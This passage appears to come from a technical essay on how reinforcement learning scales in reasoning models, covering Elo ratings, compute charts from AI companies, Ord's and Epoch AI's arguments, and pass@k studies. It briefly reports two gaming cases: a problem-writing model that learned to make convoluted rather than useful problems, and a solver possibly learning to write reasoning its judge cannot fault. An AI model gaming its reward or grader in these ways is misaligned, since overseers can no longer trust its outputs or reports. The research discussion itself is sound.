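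Elo ratings reflect which agent did better on each level, but not by how much. An agent that wins every level by one point gets the same rating as one that wins every level by a hundred, so Elo can rise steadily without a steady improvement in anything useful.

The same method would not uncover hidden progress in a reasoning model that a checker marks only as right or wrong. Suppose two models try a problem once each, with probabilities $p$ and $q$ of solving it. The first wins outright with probability $p(1-q)$, and the two draw if both pass or both fail. Its expected score is therefore

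$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q)$$

Averaged over many problems, this depends only on the difference between the two pass rates, so the rating flattens when the pass rate does. Elo adds information only when results are graded more finely than pass or fail, or when the problems get harder. Liu and colleagues, who use Elo to rate coding agents, chose tasks with continuous scores. One of their examples is packing 26 circles into a square, where raising the sum of the radii from 1 to 2 is trivial but raising it from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record.

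### How far the analogy holds

Self-play results suggest that reinforcement learning can keep improving a model as long as developers supply compute. Reasoning models train under different conditions, and most of the differences would lower their performance ceiling.

The rules of Hex determine the winner without error, whereas reasoning models depend on a verifier, and the correct answers it rejects lower their performance ceiling. Theorem proving in Lean comes closest to a board game because a computer checks every step, but the problems can be faulty. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 theorems that software had translated into Lean and kept 3,323 after removing those that a language model judged impossible to prove because of translation errors. Any impossible problem left in the set lowers the ceiling.

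In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner. Equal players each win about half their games, so the results stay informative at every skill level. A reasoning model trained with GRPO on a fixed set of problems has no such opponent. Over time, it solves more of the problems on every attempt, while others remain too hard for it to solve at all. The model learns nothing from either group under GRPO, which lowers its performance ceiling.

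Bailey and colleagues tried using a second copy of the model to write problems at the right level for the first. When they left the writer untrained, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it produced and progress slowed, although the result was still better than ordinary reinforcement learning. When they trained the writer only to produce problems that were hard but solvable, it learned to write convoluted ones. More than 80% of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The fitted ceiling with this writer was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% when a third copy of the model also graded the problems for relevance and clarity. A problem writer can make a problem difficult without making it useful, but a Hex opponent cannot go wrong in this way because the rules fix what it can do.

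The solver's answers also have to keep varying between attempts. CISPO, the loss function that Khatri and colleagues preferred, did worst of the three that Bailey and colleagues tested in plain reinforcement learning, without a problem writer. The solver gave almost identical answers on every attempt, so it solved each problem either always or never. Adding the problem writer did not help, because the writer gets no reward for problems that the solver always or never solves.

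Self-play also produces an endless supply of new positions, while Khatri and colleagues reused one pool of problems. Reusing problems may lower the ceiling, though the evidence is mixed. Oware agents could generate as many games as they needed, but the largest networks still got worse because of which positions came up most often. New problems aimed at a model's failures seem to help more. The solver with a trained writer and grader eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved.

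Starting from a pretrained model is the one difference that should clearly help. AlphaZero can begin with random moves because every game of Hex has a winner, even when both players move at random. A language model with random parameters would almost never solve a competition problem, so it would have almost no reward to learn from. Pretraining enables it to solve some problems and gives it knowledge that it could not acquire from a few thousand of them. Shen and colleagues trained chess language models on fixed puzzles, not by self-play, and found that more pretraining also increased the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

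Starting from human text may also limit the strategies a model finds. AlphaZero can find strategies that no person has played, while a pretrained model mostly samples methods that its training text made likely, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples. The same chess experiments are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles solved in one attempt more than the share solved in 16 attempts, and additional pretraining was often a better use of compute for raising the 16-attempt share.

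## Returns to reinforcement-learning compute in frontier models

The 200,000-GPU cluster that xAI used to train *Grok 4* (2025) could supply 100,000 GPU-hours, the budget of the longest open run, in half an hour. Companies working at that scale have published a few charts of performance against reinforcement-learning compute, but none of the charts gives the absolute amount of compute.

### What the companies have charted

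OpenAI published the first chart of returns to reinforcement-learning compute with o1 in 2024, and showed a longer one in the o3 launch livestream in April 2025. xAI published one that July, and *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) included two for Meta's newest reasoning model.

| Model charted | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | AIME accuracy, one attempt | Training compute, log scale | Absolute compute, model size |
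| o1 and o3 | AIME accuracy | Compute, log scale | Absolute compute, what the axis counts |
| Grok 4 | Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, one attempt | Compute | Any numbers on the axis |
| Muse Spark | Share of training problems solved in 1 and in 16 attempts; accuracy on held-out tasks | Training steps | Compute per step, the names of the tasks |

A companion to the o1 chart plotted the same accuracy against inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question. A later version of the figure labels the axes with relative values, and both panels span about a hundredfold increase in compute.

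The o3 chart covers a ten-thousandfold increase, but the presenters did not explain the axis. Epoch AI reads it as reasoning training alone because the first o1 point is at about 25% on AIME, which would be unlikely for a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training. OpenAI (2025) said it had raised inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude along with training compute, so o3's lead over o1 is not purely a return on reinforcement learning.

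xAI reported smooth gains from more than ten times as much compute as it had used before. It also claimed a sixfold improvement in compute efficiency and extended its training problems from mostly mathematics and code to many other subjects. The chart therefore follows one run, and it can't be joined to the curve for an earlier Grok model.

Meta described the growth in performance on training problems as log-linear in the number of steps. Performance on held-out problems matters more, but Meta says only that it rises smoothly. The number of steps is also a poor measure of compute here, because the compute per step changed during the run. Meta penalises long reasoning, and on some tests the model's answers grew longer, then became much shorter, then grew again.

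Two other disclosures are supported by even less data. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model and saw continued gains on its private benchmark. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said his company sees log-linear gains on a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no figures.

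### Ord's argument from the slopes

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts to argue that reinforcement learning gives poor returns and will soon become too expensive to scale.

He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a first-generation reasoning model, with the earlier model it probably came from, and found that reinforcement learning improved scores only a little at a fixed answer length. Most of the gain came from the new model's ability to use answers about 30 times longer. Training the first reasoning models cost perhaps 1% more than training their base models, but running them with these longer answers cost 30 times more per question.

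Ord then compares the two o1 panels. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The training slope is roughly half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. Ord finds similar inference slopes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles.

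On the o3 chart, which serves as a check, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as compute increases 10,000-fold. For each chart, the table gives the compute needed to go from 20% to 80%, calculated first with a straight line and then with a log-sigmoid curve that runs from 0 to 100%.

| Chart | Accuracy | Increase in compute | 20% to 80%, straight line | 20% to 80%, log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
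| o1 | 33% to 66% | 100× | 4,300× | 11,000× |
| o1 and o3 | 26% to 88% | 10,000× | 7,400× | 4,500× |

The figure of 10,000 is a fair round number for these charts, if slightly high. However, if Ord's readings of the o1 training panel were each off by three points, the straight-line estimate could be anywhere from about 1,200 to 28,000.

Ten times more reinforcement learning should therefore be worth about as much as three times more inference, since three is roughly the square root of ten. In OpenAI's charts of score against cost, o3 reaches o1's scores at about a third of the cost, which matches this prediction. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on two benchmarks. Ord notes that this would fit a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's compute, so the comparison can't test the rule.

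Ord then converts to pretraining, where each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the last. He cites two estimates that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference. That is three tenfold increases, and doubling them gives six, or a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. The conversion from pretraining to inference is the weakest step in his argument. One of his two sources is Jones's study of Hex, where each tenfold increase in training matched about a fifteenfold increase in search. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training matches a 225-fold increase in search, not 1,000-fold, and squaring 225 gives an increase in reinforcement learning of about 50,000 times instead of a million. The difference comes entirely from the choice of exchange rate, and neither figure was measured on reasoning models.

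The last premise is that reinforcement learning initially used so little compute that early increases barely affected the total cost of training. The next table gives reinforcement-learning compute as a multiple of pretraining compute.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Rise in total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
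| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Under Ord's rule, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute gives the same gain. When that increase raises the total training cost by only 9%, it is much cheaper than tripling the cost of every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the training cost by 5.5. Ord believed that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4, based on a bar chart in its launch video, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. A further millionfold increase for Grok 4 would mean replacing each GPU in its data centre with five data centres of the same size.

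In the first version of the essay, from October 2025, he expected one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. In a November revision, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. After that, he argued, companies would have to rely on longer answers, which would cost them money with every use.

### Objections to the argument

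The most serious objection readers raised to the essay was that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable. Inference scaling also levels off, and reinforcement learning may raise the level at which it does so. If the 10,000-to-100 ratio held everywhere, a version of Grok 4 without its reinforcement learning should match the finished model when given 100 times more inference, which few people would expect. Ord largely accepted this, and replied that the benefit of reinforcement learning comes mostly through longer reasoning, so a company that wants the gain has to pay for both. On that reading, the ratio applies only to scores that either kind of scaling could reach.

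Another objection concerned Ord's explanation for the shallow slope. He had linked it to an estimate that reinforcement learning extracts less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. But a constant inefficiency of any size shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope falls only if training becomes less efficient as it goes on.

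Longer answers would have that effect. In the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, average answer length grew roughly in line with the number of steps. If length grows as the $k$th power of the number of steps $s$, total compute grows as

$$C \propto \int_0^{s} t^{k}\,dt \propto s^{k+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log s = \frac{\log C}{k+1} + \text{constant}$$

With $k = 1$, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be if answer length stayed constant. Ord agreed that this could explain part of what he had observed. If so, a company could change the slope by limiting answer length, as Meta does.

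The supply of training problems could also affect returns to compute. While reinforcement learning was cheap, companies could add compute more easily than good problems, and a run that reuses the same problems may improve more slowly. As compute becomes the larger expense, spending on new problems makes more sense, and returns might recover, though there is no public measurement of how much.

### Epoch AI's reply

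Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's case. It agrees that spending on inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve with more inference, and that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. It disagrees about how long the inference cost lasts and how much the charts can prove.

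The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to about five a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which it attributes to better hardware, more efficient software and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. At a factor of 10 a year, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

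Epoch AI adds that models may stop being useful below a certain size, and that models trained by imitation look better on benchmarks than in use. The cost figures also cover only matching an old result, whereas Ord is worried about the cost of the next one. If the next advance needs 1,000 times more inference, costs falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year would take three to four years to offset the increase. That delay could be expensive for a company competing to be first.

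Epoch AI objects that Ord estimated the slope from a few points on charts with no absolute numbers. It also notes that Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO on comparable benchmarks in their experiments. If a better recipe doubled the slope in OpenAI's chart, a 100-fold increase in training compute would achieve what Ord thought required a 10,000-fold increase, and reinforcement learning would scale as well as inference. The comparison comes from much smaller runs, and a steeper slope in those experiments did not always mean a higher ceiling. It therefore shows only that Ord's ratio is specific to OpenAI's recipes of 2024 and 2025, and nobody outside the companies knows the current ratio.

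### The 2025 forecast and what followed

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs by 2026, after which reasoning compute would grow more slowly and progress might slow too. It put the largest runs above $10^{26}$ operations, about 170 times its figure for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1. With reasoning training growing tenfold every three to five months, the gap would close in roughly 8 to 15 months. This forecast doesn't depend on any slope of performance against compute.

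The first part came true quickly for at least one company. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". In February 2026, Cursor said that its post-training had used more compute than the pretraining of its base model. Exceeding a base model's pretraining compute is a lower bar than matching the largest runs in the industry. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have made no comparable public statements.

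Even these two claims depend on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where most of the work is generating text. At the midpoints of these ranges, a GPU-hour of pretraining performs twice as many operations as a GPU-hour of reinforcement learning.

The second part, a slowdown in the growth of reasoning compute, is harder to check because the companies don't publish the totals. Chip supply does limit their growth, however. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that they cannot do this indefinitely.

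Capability growth has not slowed. An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, o1 scored about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 12 points a year over the first interval and 16 over the second.

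### Why rising capability leaves the ceiling open

These gains are evidence against a stall in progress by late 2026, though neither Epoch AI nor Ord quite predicted one. They are weak evidence on whether reinforcement learning has a ceiling, because the index records only the best model available at each date. In Jones's Hex experiments, the best agent kept improving even though each individual agent levelled off. Similarly, the index could rise in the same way whether a company's models never levelled off or the company trained each one until it did and then started again with a better base model.

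Cursor's releases show how much can change between two points on such a trend. Composer 1.5 used the same pretrained model as Composer 1 with 20 times more reinforcement learning. This is close to a controlled comparison, though Composer 1.5 also learned to summarise its own work when it ran out of context. For Composer 2, in March 2026, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and pretrained it further on code, having found that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May, describes a model built from the same Kimi checkpoint, with 25 times more synthetic tasks than Composer 2 and a new training method that gives feedback on individual mistakes.

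Composer 2.5 also illustrates why a company has little reason to let a ceiling appear. The model came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. If the problem set had stayed fixed, the pass rate would have flattened, and a curve fitted to it would have had an asymptote. Because the problems kept getting harder, pass rates from different points in the run are not directly comparable.

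OpenAI's models would offer the best case for isolating the effect of reinforcement learning if o1, o3 and GPT-5 all use GPT-4o as their base model, as SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, claims. Every gain between them would then come from post-training. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Even if the claim is right, o3 came with ten times more inference-time reasoning as well as ten times more training compute, and OpenAI has not disclosed the problems, loss function or amount of compute behind GPT-5.

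## Evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the problems a model can solve

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning raised the pass rates of the open reasoning models they tested but left the models unable to solve some problems that their base models could solve. Their paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. If they are right, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

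### Why pass@k curves cross

Pass@k is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over the problems in a benchmark, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. On a benchmark of two problems, a base model might solve each one 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the first 90% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time.

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
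|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.500 |
| 14 | 0.512 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.505 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.816 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The trained model scores nine times as high as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the 14th. By 100 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem, so the trained model's large gain there no longer gives it an advantage, and its small loss on the second problem halves its benchmark score. With 100,000 attempts, the trained model catches up again.

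Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If only one of 1,024 sampled answers is correct, the problem's score is 1/8 at $k=128$ and 1 at $k=1{,}024$. Yue and colleagues set $n$, the number of answers sampled per problem, equal to the largest $k$ on each curve, so each curve is noisiest at its right-hand end, especially on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

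### The experiments

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had already trained and released, comparing each with the model it started from.

| Domain | Starting models | Training projects | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleRLZoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
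| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

The researchers sampled up to 128 answers per problem on the easier mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on AIME and AMC. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples to help the base model format its answers.

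With one attempt per problem ($k=1$), the trained models were ahead in every domain. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. The Oat-Zero and DAPO models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME and still lost the lead. In *ProxyThinker* (2025), a 7B model trained on visual reasoning led its starting model only up to four attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the reverse for some tool-using agents, which started behind their base models and passed them with more attempts.

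Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, DAPO, Reinforce++, RLOO and ReMax), using 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the models on 821 held-out problems from the same source and on MATH500, and followed the GRPO run further.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
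| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| Six algorithms (range) | 23.8–28.1 | 67.0–69.7 | 73.5–75.6 | 96.4–97.4 |
| GRPO, step 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, step 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These results don't fully support the claim that base models always win at large $k$. All six algorithms beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three also beat it on Omni-MATH, though by less than a point. The clear loss came with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, the GRPO model's score on the Omni-MATH test rose 3 points with one attempt but fell more than 4 points with 256.

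The small training set may explain some of this. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps is about 29 passes over the 2,000 problems. By the end, the model solved 42.5% of the training problems on one attempt but 28.3% of the new ones, a sign of overfitting. However, pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%, so the model was becoming less able to find solutions even to problems it was training on.

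Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly, though it stayed below the base model's. Adding a weak KL penalty lowered pass@128 considerably and left pass@1 about the same, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's variety.

### Whether the base model already had the reasoning

Yue and colleagues argue that the model learned almost no new methods during training, and they offer three kinds of evidence. Lower coverage alone would not show this, because coverage can fall even if the model learns some new methods.

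On Minerva, reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on many problems from low to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number of problems the model never solved. Most of the gain in the average success rate therefore came from problems the base model could already solve sometimes.

They then listed which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. On a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20. The trained model failed on four problems that the starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had missed. These lists depend on the number of samples, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

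Finally, they measured how surprising the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $P$ is the probability the base model gives each token. Low perplexity means the base model predicts the text well. On two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's most typical answers.

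This is the weakest of the three tests, partly because it covers only two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a single decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution includes one token that the base model would choose once in 10,000 times, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%, yet the base model would find the solution at most about once in 10,000 attempts. The test shows that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's text on average, but not that it would have reached the same solution.

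### Distillation as a comparison

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built from it. Oat-Zero trained one by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained the other by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate answers written by a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every $k$.

The comparison with distillation shows that further training doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation adds new reasoning patterns, while reinforcement learning only makes existing ones more frequent. But the teacher was a far larger model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The result shows that a 7B model can learn to solve more problems from good examples, but it doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning helped the teacher produce those examples.

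### From a lower curve to a bounded capacity

The argument from these results to a ceiling has several steps:

1. At large $k$, the trained model has a lower pass@k than the base model.
2. A problem is within a model's capacity if at least one of its $k$ answers is correct.
3. Training therefore reduces capacity.
4. Since the base model also solves nearly everything that the trained model solves, the base model's capacity is an upper limit on what this kind of training can achieve.

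*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which can generate the words of an answer in any order. It treats high pass@k as a general indication that reinforcement learning can teach the model a problem. Repeated failure over a very large number of samples suggests that the problem lies beyond the model's "intrinsic reasoning boundary".

Critics object mainly to the argument's second step, because a model may answer a problem correctly without being able to solve it. The fourth step is also questionable, because a limit observed at one sampling budget may not hold at another.

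### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time, so a high pass@1024 on AIME is possible without doing any mathematics. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case, a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. The untrained model solved every problem in the set when given 8,192 attempts at each.

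Yue and colleagues considered whether lucky guesses could explain the crossing. They saw the same crossing in code, where passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible, and on MATH500 and Minerva, where many answers are fractions, roots or formulas that are hard to guess. On GSM8K and AIME, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems, those with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, which contains school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, they first removed the problems that the 7B model could sometimes answer without any working, leaving 18 of 30. On the hardest of these, the base model had sound solutions to 5 and the trained model to 4.

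The readings show that base models find real solutions to hard problems. They are weaker evidence that the base model solves more problems than the RL-trained model, since a difference of one problem on each test is far too small to confirm this.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an answer as correct only if the chain of thought, the working a model writes before its answer, is also sound. If 10 of 1,024 answers to a problem are right but all 10 have faulty working, pass@1024 is 1 and CoT-Pass@1024 is 0.

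An 8B model distilled from a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 checked each solution three times. It rejected one base-model solution to a problem about a rhombus inscribed in a hyperbola. The base model had wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square but still reached the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a model trained from it with DAPO. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended.

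This is the best evidence that guessing inflates the base model's apparent coverage on AIME. But it depends on a judge from the DeepSeek family, which may rate the explicit, step-by-step style that reinforcement learning encourages more highly. The judge's instructions were to look for missing steps, which could penalise a base model that reaches a valid answer tersely. Using the same model for all three checks makes them less helpful than they seem, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their training curves could also mean that the model learns to write reasoning in which the judge can't find an error.

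Guessing also does not explain every result. On Minerva, the trained model did not improve even on the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues attribute this to training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the gain was small. For a distilled 7B model that already reasoned well, further reinforcement learning produced no clear gap at large $k$ on AIME, with or without the check on reasoning. In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues (2025) called pass@k a flawed measure in general. In the final version, they limit the criticism to mathematics and accept pass@k as reliable for code, where they tested other models and found wider coverage after training.

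### A boundary at what budget

A language model normally gives every possible string of tokens some probability. As $k$ grows, pass@k therefore approaches 100% for both the base model and the trained model, so neither has an absolute limit on the problems it can solve.

Yue and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning with millions of samples might find a solution that the base model reaches once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but almost certainly won't find one that it reaches once in 10 billion. This is a good answer, and it means the capacity boundary depends on the training budget. Their GRPO run drew 8 answers per problem on each of about 29 passes, or roughly 230 attempts per problem. The base model's pass@256 is thus a fair estimate of the share of training problems on which such a run would produce at least one correct answer if the model didn't change as it trained.

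Training on some problems raises a model's success rate on others, which is why its pass rate on held-out problems improves. A problem that the base model would solve once in a million attempts could become feasible after the model has learned easier ones. The base model's pass@k measures its ability before training, so experiments on trained models are needed to show whether training can extend that ability.

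Larger sampling budgets have also settled some disputes about what a model can solve. Nvidia reported that AceReason-Nemotron, which it trained by reinforcement learning from a distilled 7B model, solved four AIME problems that the distilled model had failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling the distilled model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. Likewise, a trained model that appears to have lost the ability to solve a problem after 1,024 attempts might still solve it with 5,120.

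Dragoi and colleagues propose to replace the number of attempts with a required level of reliability. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. In the two-problem example, the base model has a Cover@0.05 of 100% and a Cover@0.5 of zero, while the trained model scores 50% on both. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of $\tau$:

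$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

The average value of $\tau$ under this weighting is $1/(k+1)$, so pass@1024 mostly reflects how many problems a model solves more than about once in a thousand tries. On five types of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, GRPO raised the share of problems the model solved at least 20% of the time from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share it solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%.

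These figures bear on a different question from the one Yue and colleagues asked. A model that solves a problem by valid reasoning once in 50 attempts gets no credit at $\tau = 0.2$, even though reinforcement learning can build on such a success rate. Cover@τ shows which levels of reliability improve, but it can't distinguish rare but valid reasoning from lucky guessing.

### Sampling settings

Whether every string has some probability also depends on how researchers sample. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. When a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 97.5% and 2.5%. If the software applies the temperature first, as common libraries do, the top-p rule removes the second token. The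 model then never takes an approach that it would otherwise take one time in ten, however large $k$ is.

Reinforcement learning usually concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so the same cut-off can remove more of the trained model's alternatives. Yue and colleagues also trained at a temperature of 1.0, so their test left out some answers the model would have produced in training.

Researchers tested whether reduced variety in the trained model's output explains why its pass@k is lower than the base model's. They raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on AMC 2023. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost variety accounts for some of the gap and probably not all of it.

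### One attempt or many

The crossing doesn't matter to someone who asks a question only once. In the experiment with six algorithms, reinforcement learning raised the pass rate on MATH500 from 34.5% to about 75%, and the base model needs many attempts to match that. A high pass@256 is of little use without a way to tell which of the 256 answers is correct. Yue and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning is useful in practice, and say they use pass@k to study capacity, not everyday performance.

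The objection is weaker when a program can check the answers, as it can for the problems used in this training. A programmer with good unit tests can generate 256 solutions and keep one that passes, so the base model may be the better choice for them if sampling is cheap enough.

Yue and colleagues said they were "not making such a strong claim" when asked whether they claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its base, and added that larger models and more data might change the result. They were less guarded in their paper, which describes the abilities of trained models as bounded by those of the base model. In his NeurIPS talk, Yue limited his summary to current open-source training, but he also showed a preliminary test in which the pattern still held for Magistral Medium, a near-frontier reasoning model from Mistral.

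## Evidence that reinforcement learning widens the problems a model can solve, and what decides the direction

Yue and colleagues allowed that better training might let a model solve problems its base model could not, and other groups soon reported that it had. In *ProRL* (2025), a study of unusually long reinforcement-learning runs, Mingjie Liu and colleagues found wider coverage on tasks that the base model did badly, such as two-dimensional letter puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check. Long runs on large mixed datasets make it hard to tell why coverage grew, so later studies used smaller, more controlled tasks.

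### From no correct answers to nearly all

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a coding benchmark built from families of problems that a generator can produce in any number. One group of families is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. The researchers invented a new programming notation for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have appeared in pretraining data. The family they studied most closely has 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles, each requiring a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given sequence of colours.

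The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a pass@128 of zero. If that means it failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Partial credit worked much better as a warm-up for the pass-or-fail reward. After the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct for about 450 more steps, and then the success rate jumped to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this sudden change grokking.

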